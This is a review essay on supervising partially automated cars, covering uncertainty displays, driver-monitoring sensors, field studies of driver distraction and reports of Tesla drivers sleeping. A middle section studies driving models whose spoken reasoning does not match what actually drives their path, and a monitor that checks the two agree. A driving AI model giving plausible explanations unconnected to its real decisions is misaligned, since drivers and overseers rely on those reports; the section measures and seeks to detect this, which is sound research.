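In *Towards Trustworthy Automation* (2016), Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues compared two ways of preparing a distracted driver to take over. The car can show how confident it is in its own actions ("internal awareness") or what is unusual on the road ("external awareness"). Ten people at the University of California, Berkeley, watched videos in a moving simulator while the car drove for three to five minutes at a time. Beeps and a countdown then gave them five seconds' notice that they would have to drive. They had to take over because the automated route had ended, there was a fixed obstacle such as roadworks, or another vehicle was behaving erratically.

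Each person tried five displays. The basic one showed the speed, who was in control and the countdown. A second added a smiling, neutral or frowning face to show the car's confidence. A third put a general hazard symbol near the location of the anomaly, and a fourth showed the particular hazard. The last combined the face with the particular hazard.

The display of the particular hazard ranked best overall, followed by the general symbol, the combination, the face and the basic display. Drivers who saw the particular hazard needed the least time to find the reason for the handover. The face did worst when the hazard was a moving vehicle, where drivers used the brake and accelerator more heavily than with any other display. Because the face still ranked above the basic display overall, the results support a narrower conclusion than the claim in the paper's abstract that expressing uncertainty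 had an "adverse effect" on driver experience and performance. They suggest that a face was less helpful than information about the hazard and may have done harm when the hazard was moving.

Even that conclusion is tentative, because the study had ten participants and no significance tests. Some drivers noticed the large general symbol out of the corner of an eye before the first beep, so part of its advantage may have come from the extra time. Drivers spent more of the journey absorbed in the videos when they had the hazard displays, which Rezvani and colleagues attribute to greater trust. The experiment allowed drivers to watch videos, but the same effect would be dangerous in a Level 2 car.

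### Showing confidence continuously

Other experiments found that displaying uncertainty does help. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed some simulator drivers a schematic uncertain face when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers who weren't shown the face. They also seemed to have better situation awareness and to know more about the system's fallibility, and they trusted the system more. In the same year, Helldin and three colleagues tested a scale of seven bars. Kunze and colleagues report that drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than a control group but still took over faster.

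Kunze and colleagues then ran the most informative of these experiments. Their 34 participants spent 20 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles an hour while they searched for targets on a tablet. One group had a stylised heart on the instrument panel. It beat 50 times a minute in clear air and up to 140 in thick fog, and the screen flashed red for half a second when the rate rose. Near the end, in thick fog, the car came upon a stopped vehicle and issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have collided.

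Drivers with the heartbeat display kept a larger safety margin during takeovers. Their shortest time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds, against 1.64 for the others. The standardised difference, *d*, was 0.77, so the gap was about three-quarters of the typical spread between individual drivers. The drivers with the display also swerved less sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 2.5 (*d* = 0.96). They reacted only slightly faster (2.09 seconds against 2.36), and chance could explain that difference. They probably did better because they already knew more about the traffic when the takeover request sounded. When the researchers froze the simulation midway and asked about the surroundings, this group answered more questions correctly.

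Drivers with the display trusted the car less as the fog thickened and moved their attention from the tablet to the road. Drivers without it could also see the fog through the windscreen, but their trust and their work on the tablet did not change with visibility. Both groups had been told that the system could make mistakes, but drivers apparently do not work out for themselves that fog affects a car's sensors.

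The display had drawbacks. Drivers spent 12 per cent of their time before the takeover request looking at it, and they reported more effort. They completed fewer searches even in clear air, because they had to keep checking whether the number had changed. In a doctoral thesis, Kunze (2019) tested a display designed for peripheral vision and found that it reduced both the glances and the effort.

### When the car has missed the hazard

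A heartbeat linked to a failure detector won't speed up during a silent failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drivers can catch such failures if they can see what the car perceives and plans. In a motion simulator in Guangzhou, 48 experienced drivers aged 23 to 42 each faced six silent failures with no alarm, including a pedestrian crossing against a red light and another stepping out from behind a parked car.

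A quarter of the drivers had no extra display. Another quarter had a head-up display that drew coloured boxes round the objects the car had detected. A third group saw the planned path as a green line with a shaded stopping zone, and the rest saw both boxes and path. During a failure, the hazard had no box, or the green line ran through it, or both. The display could therefore reveal an error that the system had not detected.

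Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers without a display (the average rating was 5.2). They also rated it 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the path, perhaps because the combined display was too cluttered. Drivers who rated their awareness higher were more likely to take over successfully.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays improved takeovers by improving drivers' awareness. Their statistical model splits each display's effect on takeover success into an indirect effect through awareness and a direct effect. For the boxes, the indirect effect was 0.43 on the model's scale and the direct effect was close to zero. For the planned path alone, the indirect effect was 0.33 and the direct effect was −0.34, so the two nearly cancel. The direct effects are very uncertain, and none differs reliably from zero.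 Still, the evidence that the boxes helped is clearly better than the evidence that the path did.

The order of events weakens the causal claim, because drivers rated their awareness after each failure, when they already knew how it had ended. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well remember having been alert. Conditions on the road also mattered a great deal. Drivers acted on average 1.1 seconds before the end of the event. Darkness cut that margin by 0.59 seconds, and it was 1.06 seconds shorter for initially hidden hazards than for visible ones. (The paper's discussion describes higher awareness at night, but its results show lower awareness.)

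The trust ratings are more worrying. Showing the path raised trust by 15.5 points compared with no display, and showing boxes and path together raised it by 20.8, on a scale where the average was 46. Drivers gave these ratings after watching the system miss a hazard, up to six times in one session. A smooth green line may make the system look competent even when the line leads into a pedestrian. Higher trust is hard to justify in a system that has just failed, though Wang and colleagues treat it as a benefit.

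End-to-end models may have no list of detected objects to display. If engineers add a separate network to produce the boxes, it may detect a van that the driving model ignores, and the driver will see a reassuring box around the van even though the car is about to hit it.

### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in the signals' content explain much of the conflict between the Berkeley results and the later ones. A frowning face does not show the driver where to look. The heartbeat display did not identify a cause either, but drivers could see the fog and connect the two. They also had more time. The displayed heart beat at its fastest for the last 40 seconds before the takeover request, long enough for drivers to put the tablet aside and study the traffic, while the Berkeley drivers had a five-second countdown.

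The experiments also differ in how often control changed hands. Each Berkeley participant went through 30 handovers and each of Wang and colleagues' drivers met six failures, but Kunze and colleagues deliberately used only one. People who expect trouble every few minutes probably watch a display more carefully than commuters who have had none for a month. The Berkeley group, Beller and colleagues, and Kunze and colleagues all tested drivers who were free to do something else. A supervising driver should already be watching the road, so a dashboard display has less to add, and glancing at it takes their eyes off the road.

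The most important limitation of these experiments is that their signals were far more accurate than real ones. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, the displayed heart rate followed the fog exactly, and the only failure came when the heart rate was highest. Wang and colleagues scripted their overlays so that a missing box correctly indicated a missed hazard. Neither experiment shows what drivers do when a display signals no danger before a crash or warns them for an hour without reason.

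A simple sum shows why this matters. Suppose a driver without a display catches a share $c_0$ of the car's serious errors. With a display, the driver catches a share $c_w$ of the errors that it flags and $c_s$ of those during which it stays calm. If it flags a share *d* of all errors, it makes the driver safer only when

$$d\,c_w + (1-d)\,c_s > c_0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad d > \frac{c_0 - c_s}{c_w - c_s}$$

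If a driver catches 60 per cent of errors without a display, but with one catches 90 per cent of flagged errors and 40 per cent of unflagged ones, the display helps only if it flags more than 40 per cent of errors. With a display that flagged 28 per cent, the best detection rate in the BATON results at one false alarm an hour, this driver would catch 54 per cent of errors, down from 60.

The figures for the driver are invented, and the result depends on whether a calm display makes people relax. If it doesn't, $c_s$ equals $c_0$ and even a poor detector helps a little, ignoring its false alarms. The evidence on whether people relax is mixed. Helldin's drivers looked away for longer when they had the bars, but Kunze and colleagues' drivers kept checking the heart and did not trust the car more in clear air. Twenty minutes is too short to know whether they would still be checking after six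 months.

### Screens, sounds and speech

A continuous display can show small changes in the system's uncertainty without interrupting the driver, but the driver has to look at it. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who monitored an uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes in it. A head-up display keeps the driver's eyes towards the road, but its graphics can clutter the view.

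Sound and vibration reach a driver who is looking elsewhere. After the Berkeley experiment, participants' average rating of the importance of audio warnings rose by 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 for visual warnings. In other simulator work, sounds and vibrations that conveyed the car's uncertainty improved trust and perceived safety. But a tone or a buzzing seat carries little detail, and a continuous one would be hard to tolerate, so both are better for signalling a change of state than for giving a steady report.

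Speech can name the problem and leave the driver's eyes free, but it is slow. At 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes four seconds, and a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 125 metres in that time. A spoken message therefore works best for something well ahead, such as the shifted lane at the roadworks. If the car has only just detected a stopped van, it should make a sharp sound and brake.

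### Warnings that drivers learn to ignore

Drivers may stop paying attention to all these signals if most are false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If only about one alarm in 120 is real, as in the earlier example, drivers can reasonably get into the habit of ignoring them all, and they will then ignore the real one too. Quieter alarms, such as Tesla's degraded-vision alert without its chime, are easier to miss.

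Part of the answer is for warnings to name a hazard. A warning of low confidence seems false whenever the car goes on to cope, but a driver warned about cones can see at a glance that they are there, even if the car could have handled them. Unnecessary warnings should therefore do less damage to the system's credibility when they name a hazard. The Berkeley ranking fits this argument, though the experiment did not test it over time.

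Warnings can also rise in stages, from a faded lane line on the display, to a soft tone with a few words about the cause, to a loud alarm if danger is imminent. Kunze and colleagues found that drivers' trust and their attention to the tablet varied in steps with the level of uncertainty, so people can use a graded signal. Staging the warnings keeps the loud alarm rare and gives a driver who notices the faded line more time to respond.

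Neither remedy deals fully with silent failures. A car that has mistaken a van for clutter cannot name the van, and its warnings will not escalate if its risk score stays low. None of these simulator experiments lasted long enough to measure warning fatigue, which would take months of ordinary driving with a detector that makes realistic mistakes.

### Whether spoken explanations give the real reason

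Some newer driving systems, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, write a short piece of reasoning such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then output a trajectory. Designers may want to have the car read that reasoning aloud to the driver.

Explaining why a car acts can improve people's understanding and trust more than describing the action alone, according to earlier findings summarised in *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car assistant should speak. In *What's Happening* (2025), a system that used a language model to explain the car's behaviour raised passengers' trust by over 8 per cent on average. The gain was over 30 per cent in ordinary conditions, where passengers needed explanations least, and smaller in low visibility and emergency braking.

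*What Did My Car Say?* (2024) and the thesis *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) report a simulated-driving experiment with 232 people, in which errors in the car's explanations made passengers less comfortable, less willing to rely on the car and less confident in its driving, even though the driving was unchanged. When the explanations had a few errors, passengers' comfort depended more on how difficult and dangerous the scene was than when the explanations were accurate. There was no such increase when there were many errors, which suggests that passengers were reacting to the errors themselves.

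Those passengers could notice the mistakes. A plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the car's behaviour is harder to notice. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes two ways this can happen. In some designs, the model produces both the text and the path from the same visual features, and the path does not depend on the text. In designs where the path can depend on the text, the model may still learn not to use the text, because going straight from images to a path is easier.

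To find out whether a model's stated reasoning affects its driving, researchers change the words and see whether the path changes. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber did this with models driving in a simulator (*VLADriveBench*, 2026). One model, ORION, looked trustworthy at first because its stated intention matched its action in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation. The researchers then took reasoning it had given while braking and inserted it on an empty road. The distance ORION planned to travel over the next three seconds shrank by 0.44 metres on average, but the text's meaning was not the cause. The distance shrank by 0.43 metres when they shuffled the words into nonsense, and by 0.85 metres when they replaced the text with the word "depicts" repeated over and over.

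Alpamayo 1.5, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, behaved very differently. When the researchers inserted reasoning about a car in the way, the model travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. Nguyen and colleagues regard this effect as an upper limit, because the model had learned from real roads and the simulator's images probably weakened its vision.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran similar tests on recorded scenes from real roads. They compared each change in the path with the change caused by blanking out the cameras, after subtracting the effect of rephrasing the text. They also counted how often the unedited path ended on the side, left or right, given in the model's text.

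| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of changing the stated decision | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 7% | about 0% | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | about 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

(The effects are percentages of the camera-blanking effect. The rows for AutoVLA and ORION come from a different set of scenes from the other two.)

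AutoVLA usually goes in the direction its text states, but removing the text affects its path more than changing the text's meaning does. Alpamayo-1.5 responds to changes in meaning, but its stated direction matched its path less than half the time. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because Alpamayo often describes small movements, such as a nudge to the left round a parked truck, and on a road that bends right such a path can still end on the right. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart, which suggests full turns, and those are much easier to match to the text.

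Manalu and colleagues also edited objects out of the images. The models' new explanations no longer mentioned those objects, an encouraging sign that the text reflects what is in view. But the new paths did not always match the new explanations.

An explanation can also name something that is present but isn't the reason for what the car does. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car crossing a junction on a green light, with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and a parked vehicle nearby. All three are visible, but only the light explains why the car is moving. On 7,285 questions about such causes, five in six of which had only two possible answers, the best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent correctly and four did worse than chance. Across the models, accuracy on these questions had no statistical relationship with accuracy in planning a path for the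 altered scene. This comparison between models cannot show whether any one model's explanation affects the path it plans, which is what the editing tests measure.

Training can make a model's explanations somewhat more faithful. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had a person compare 200 pairs of outputs from two versions of Alpamayo, before and after further training by trial and error. The planned paths often improved even when the explanations stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a model with rewards for reasoning that matched the scene, was consistent from step to step and agreed with the path. It scored 4 per cent higher for faithfulness than a model trained only to align words and actions, and 18 per cent higher than one trained only on path accuracy. As the paper acknowledges, a consistent explanation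 can still be a rationalisation of a decision the model reached in some other way.

A supervising driver most urgently needs to know whether the car's explanation matches what it is about to do. If the car says it is slowing for a pedestrian but isn't, the driver may brake a crucial second late. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies a monitor that checks for this match during the drive. The check is hard because the explanation refers to things in the scene, such as a cyclist to give way to, while the planned path is only a list of positions. With a reliable monitor, the car could withhold the explanation whenever the two disagreed and report the mismatch to the failure detector, since one of them is probably wrong.

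## Knowing whether the driver is ready

How early and how loudly a car should warn its driver depends on the driver's condition as well as the road. The car needs driver monitoring to estimate that condition and choose between a soft tone, a loud alarm and an automatic stop.

The sensors measure behaviour, such as where the eyes point and whether a hand is on the wheel. Readiness also depends on whether the driver has understood the scene and expects to have to act, which no sensor measures directly. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024) that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

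### What the sensors measure

The simplest method uses a torque sensor to measure the twisting force on the steering column. A resting hand usually adds a small, uneven pull, and if the pull is missing for several seconds, the car shows a reminder. But a relaxed hand may not pull hard enough, and a weight hung from the rim can pull with nobody holding on. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla user describes resting a hand on the wheel while the car reports that no hand is there. Some carmakers instead fit a touch-sensitive rim, which responds to light contact, but neither sensor detects where the driver is looking.

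To tell where the driver is looking, the car needs a camera facing them, usually with infrared lamps so that it works at night. Software finds the corners of the eyes, the nose and the mouth, works out which way the head is turned, and estimates the direction of gaze from the position of the pupils. It compares that direction with a map of the cabin to decide whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror, the centre screen or their lap. Dark glasses, a hat brim or low sun can hide the eyes. The software then has only the angle of the head to go on, so a driver who looks down at a phone without lowering their head can seem attentive.

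The same camera measures eyelid closure. A common drowsiness score is the share of the last minute during which the lids covered at least 80 per cent of the pupil. This score rises slowly, so the car also needs a timer for single long closures to detect a driver who nods off suddenly.

A wider camera view can show the driver's posture and hands. Software locates the shoulders, elbows and wrists and detects objects such as a phone or a cup, which helps predict how long the driver will take to get their hands back on the wheel. A driver with food in both hands may be watching the road but still need a second or two to put it down.

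### From behaviour to an estimate of readiness

Many systems use fixed rules to turn these measurements into warnings. Researchers at Volvo Cars tested one such set in an experiment described below. A silent message appeared if the driver looked away from the road for more than 3.4 seconds at a stretch, or for most of the past 12 seconds. If the driver looked away for more than seven seconds or closed their eyes for more than three, the system gave a stronger warning and braked gently. Rules like these are easy to check, but they don't adjust for what is happening on the road, and looking away for three seconds matters more when approaching roadworks than on an empty, straight road.

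A learned model can combine more information. Engineers record many takeovers, usually in a simulator, and train a network to predict from the preceding seconds of sensor data how long each driver will need. The prediction should be a range of likely takeover times, because an average can hide the dangerous cases. With *T* for the takeover time, *B* for the time budget, *x* for the recent sensor readings and *ε* for the risk that the designer will accept, the driver counts as ready when

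$$P(T \le B \mid x) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Suppose the time budget is seven seconds, the accepted risk is 5 per cent, and the model predicts an average takeover time of four seconds for each of two drivers. One has been watching the road and has a 1 per cent chance of needing more than seven seconds. The other has been reading and has a 15 per cent chance, so only the first driver is ready.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to whether such a model is safe. If 900 drivers in 1,000 are ready, a model that labels every driver ready is 90 per cent accurate but misses all 100 who are not ready. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, recommends examining false predictions of readiness alongside average accuracy for this kind of reason.

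Feng also separates four parts of readiness: whether the driver's eyes are on the road, whether they have understood what is there, whether they mean to step in, and whether they can control the car. These develop at different speeds, so a driver's first touch of the wheel doesn't prove that all four are in place. Takeover time is also limited as a measure in a Level 2 car, because it is measured from a takeover request and a silent failure produces no request. Even if a model correctly predicts that a driver would respond within two seconds of an alarm, that prediction doesn't show whether the driver would notice a stopped van without one.

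### Drivers who looked and still crashed

The clearest evidence that watching the road is not enough comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), which reports three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees. None of them developed automation or tested cars for a living. Each person supervised a car that followed another at up to 70 kilometres an hour (about 43 miles an hour), and special software made the driving almost faultless. After 30 minutes the lead car swerved round an obstacle, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the test car would reach it. Drivers could also have seen the obstacle 14 seconds before reaching it, as they came through a bend.

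In the first experiment, 30 people received brief instructions to supervise and no reminders if they stopped. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and the longest glance lasted almost 40 seconds. One person was asleep when the dummy car appeared. This time the test car braked by itself, and only one driver began to steer before it braked.

The second experiment added a two-page manual on the car's limitations and the reminders described above, which a researcher in the back seat triggered while watching the driver's face on video. None of the 16 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds. But the car no longer braked for the bag, and five drivers hit it. All five had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. When the car drifted into the next lane fifteen minutes earlier, six of the 16 drivers did not stop it.

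In the third experiment, 60 people had half an hour of training, which explained that the system does not detect objects on the road and included videos of drivers steering or braking to avoid them. Half of the group also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who got no reminders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel in the last 15 seconds before the crash.

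In the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed. With so few people, the true rate for similar drivers could plausibly be from 19 to 39 per cent. When asked why they had not acted, many of those who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it would not respond. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. They gave these ratings after the event, when trust may have seemed a natural explanation for having done nothing.

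The paper's abstract slightly oversimplifies the result by stating that these drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of those who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who didn't crash. Watching the road clearly helps, but by these figures about 13 of the 21 who crashed did so throughout those five seconds, and a camera-based monitor would have classed all of them as attentive.

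The setting probably made people more passive than they would be in traffic. They knew they were in a study, researchers sat in the car with them, and some said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. None of the experiments had a comparison group that drove by hand, so the share of crashes due to the automation is unknown. Still, the drivers had been supervising for only half an hour, and most had heard in detail what the car could not do.

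### Attention over weeks of use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have followed drivers on ordinary roads for a month at a time. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied ten people with a Volvo S90 in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. The car's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, controls speed and keeps the car centred in its lane. The longer people used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, which leaves the steering to the driver, they were no more distracted than when driving by hand.

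Drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist as at the start, according to the correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). The study's figures need care because the researchers found errors in the coding of the Volvo videos and had to redo it. The institute also dropped a second group, who had used cruise control in a Range Rover, because their videos had not gone through the same checks.

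*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from the original ten drivers (group A) alongside two new groups, whose cars had later software. The table shows the share of time on motorway-type roads that drivers spent eating, grooming, using a phone or doing something else with their eyes and hands.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
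|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Drivers in Groups A and B were more careful with the automation on than off at first, but within a month they were less careful with it on. Group C drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They also used the system far more, and their training had emphasised its benefits while the other groups were told about its limitations, so the software may not be the reason for the difference. Some of the percentages are based on very little driving, as the last column shows. Group B's 24.7 per cent comes from about 36 minutes shared among ten people.

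The evidence on phone use is weaker than press accounts suggest, and weaker than the evidence on distraction overall. Group A handled a phone for 1.3 per cent of the time with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight and 6.3 per cent in the second. In the statistical model, the odds of phone handling were 6.6 times as high in the second fortnight as in the first, but the margin of error runs from 0.04 to 1,065, so the result is compatible with a large fall as well as a huge rise. In the other two groups, phone handling with Pilot Assist fell slightly.

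Mueller and colleagues studied 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot, which at the time monitored drivers with a torque sensor. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers received 3,858 reminders in just over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. In about half of those cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of reminders that escalated to a more urgent stage fell by 64 per cent.

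Drivers had learned how long they could look away and how to silence the reminder, usually by nudging the wheel within about three seconds. As the month went on, they looked away more and did more unrelated things around each reminder. A system that counts only escalations would therefore have recorded an improvement. The results also show that reminders change behaviour quickly, which is encouraging if engineers can measure attention more directly than by a tug on the wheel. The sample was small, so a few unusual drivers could skew the results. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 times Autopilot locked a driver out for the rest of a trip.

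### A crash with hands on the wheel

In autumn 2025 Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division, was taking his children through residential streets near San Francisco in a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Krikorian (2026) recalls in *My Self-Driving Car Crash* that during a turn the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. He had a concussion, and the children were unhurt.

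Expertise and hands on the wheel were not enough to make Krikorian a good supervisor. He had used the system for about three years, and his former team had trained people to supervise self-driving test cars. His hands were on the wheel before the crash, but by his own description he had slipped into "monitoring instead of steering", much like the Volvo drivers who waited for the car to act.

Krikorian's article doesn't establish what caused the crash. His memory of it is hazy, part of the story comes from one of his sons, and he writes that he doesn't know enough to say that Tesla's technology crashed the car. Without the car's data, readers can't tell whether the software was about to hit the wall or would have recovered if he had not steered. One crash also can't show how often attentive FSD drivers succeed or fail in preventing an accident.

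Krikorian also cites an IIHS study as finding that drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using adaptive cruise control. That figure should not be repeated without its source. The corrected Volvo study found no extra disengagement with cruise control, and IIHS withdrew the Range Rover data from that analysis.

### The 43 videos of sleeping drivers

NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, Reuters, 2026). Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about the investigation in September 2026. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) adds that California drivers had received 13 citations.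 One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system drives, and that as it has improved, "the taboo has fallen away". *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) described dozens of cases in the United States and Canada in late November.

*Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026) lists the congressman's questions to NHTSA. He asked whether the agency knew of the videos, had raised them with Tesla, and had assessed whether they indicate a systemic problem with Tesla's monitoring. He also asked what data it had on inattention, drowsiness and disengagement in crashes since January 2024, how well the cabin camera works when it is covered or the driver wears sunglasses or a hat, and what findings would lead the agency to declare a safety defect. He requested a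 reply by 30 September.

The letter also objects to a message that Tesla reportedly began to show with a 2025 software update: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". The message would encourage drivers to use a system that needs constant supervision just after the car's camera had identified them as too drowsy to supervise it well. NHTSA had raised a similar concern with Tesla during its investigation of FSD in poor visibility. Automated steering may make a drowsy driver safer for the next mile, but the message might also persuade them to carry on for another hour instead of stopping.

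If the videos are what they seem, a driver can sleep in a moving Tesla long enough for someone to film it, which is evidence that the safeguards can fail. The videos can't show how often this happens, because they don't show what share of sleeping drivers are filmed. If each of the 17 videos from 2026 shows a different car out of the 3.2 million in NHTSA's investigation, that is one car in about 190,000. But if only one sleeping driver in 1,000 ends up in a video that journalists find, there would be 17,000 sleeping drivers, or one car in about 190.

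Some clips may be staged. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* describes drivers who film themselves misusing FSD for attention. The larger number of videos in 2026 may reflect more sleeping, more cars with FSD or more interest in posting. People also fall asleep while driving by hand, but they tend to crash before anyone can film them. Measuring the actual rate of sleeping would require a random sample of cabin recordings, the hours of driving they represent, and the same measurement in cars without automation.

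### Can people supervise a nearly faultless car?

One side of this dispute holds that people cannot supervise a self-driving system and that engineers should stop asking them to. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), a blog post making this case, starts with Google's experience. About twelve years ago the company lent self-driving cars to employees for their commutes and recorded what they did. Some climbed into the back seat, and others dozed. John Krafcik, who later led the successor project, Waymo, said it was hard for them to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". Google turned to cars that never need a passenger to drive.

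Drivers can be unready to take over even when they behave well. Bainbridge warned that skills fade when a machine does the work, and that a better machine leaves people less practice. The blog post describes hypothetical cars that hand over control once in 15,000 miles, in situations too difficult for the software, to people who may have driven only a few dozen times in their lives. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* adds that attention can fail because minds wander during monotonous tasks. Psychologists call the decline in attention during long monitoring the vigilance decrement.

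Others argue that drivers disengage because of how carmakers have designed the job. They would use cameras to check the driver's eyes instead of checking the hands, and they would give the driver something to do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners of cars with Level 2 systems. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, while some others switch off. Asked about situations that most people would find unnerving, owners whose systems stay on were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel.

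An earlier IIHS survey, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), found a similar pattern. Only 12 per cent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Tesla's Autopilot and 53 per cent for Cadillac's Super Cruise. Super Cruise has long used a camera to check the driver's gaze, so this monitoring evidently does not stop drivers from overestimating the car. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and cautious people may choose different brands from bold ones.

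The Volvo experiments count against the strong version of either position. Supervision was not hopeless, since 55 of the 76 drivers who had reminders avoided the obstacle, and the reminders ended the very long glances. But more than a quarter of these drivers still crashed, despite good sensing and training. The drivers did not share the steering with the car, so the experiments did not test the most promising part of the second proposal. No month-long trial seems to have compared how drivers with shared and unshared steering respond when the car makes a serious error.

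How reliable the car is may matter more than either side allows. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish rate of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 39.1 million kilometres. Suppose every error that a supervising driver misses causes such a crash, and drivers miss 28 per cent of errors. To match the Swedish record, the car could make only one serious error in about 11 million kilometres. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one in more than 500 years, and it is hard to believe that anybody could stay alert for that long a wait. If the car instead made a serious error every 10,000 miles, its driver would have to catch all but one in roughly 2,400 to match the same record. (Many missed errors would in reality cause minor damage or none, so the true requirement is less severe.)

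These calculations support the first side when failures are sudden and silent, because a driver who has only three seconds to notice the problem, understand it and act is a weak safeguard. The driver may still be useful when a problem builds up slowly and the car gives warning. In the fog experiment by Kunze and colleagues, for example, drivers put their tablets aside and took over better when a display had prepared them.

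Removing the driver has drawbacks too. Waymo's cars operate in mapped areas with remote staff to advise them, and a privately owned car that is meant to go anywhere has no such support. Another option is to make the person the main driver and the computer the back-up, so that automation steps in when the driver is distracted. *Adaptive automation* contrasts this with "forced manual driving", in which a distracted driver loses the automation. Forced manual driving may deter misuse, but it is dangerous if the driver is asleep. The back-up arrangement also fits the insurance records better. IIHS reports that features that warn or brake in an emergency reduce claims, but it has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

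### What driver-aware systems would add

Newer proposals try to estimate what the driver expects as well as where they look. A European patent application, *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (2020), describes a way to estimate the risk that a driver expects more of the automation than it can do. That mismatch is what mattered in the Volvo experiments, but a patent application isn't evidence that anyone can measure it. Gaze may offer a clue. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, a simulator study, tried to infer from drivers' spontaneous eye movements whether the person or the car was driving. If eye movements differ reliably between the two cases, a supervising driver whose eyes move like a passenger's may not be ready, even while looking at the road.

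Feng considers cars that could check whether a driver is ready by talking to them. In Feng's example, a car approaching unfamiliar roadworks asks a driver who is watching a film to look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The glance may mean that the driver has understood the scene or is simply doing as asked, and the reply may express willingness more than ability. By asking, the car has also changed the behaviour it is trying to measure, so a model trained on spontaneous glances may misjudge a requested one.

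A more specific question, such as which lane is open, would test understanding better. But it takes time and attention. If a takeover request would leave 12 seconds and the question and answer take five, the driver has seven seconds left, and the condition for readiness becomes

$$P(T \le B - q \mid x, a) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

where *q* is the time spent on the exchange and *a* is the answer. The question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the car does next and the remaining time is still enough. Feng accordingly wants one planner to choose both the conversation and the driving, so that the car might slow down while it waits for a reply.

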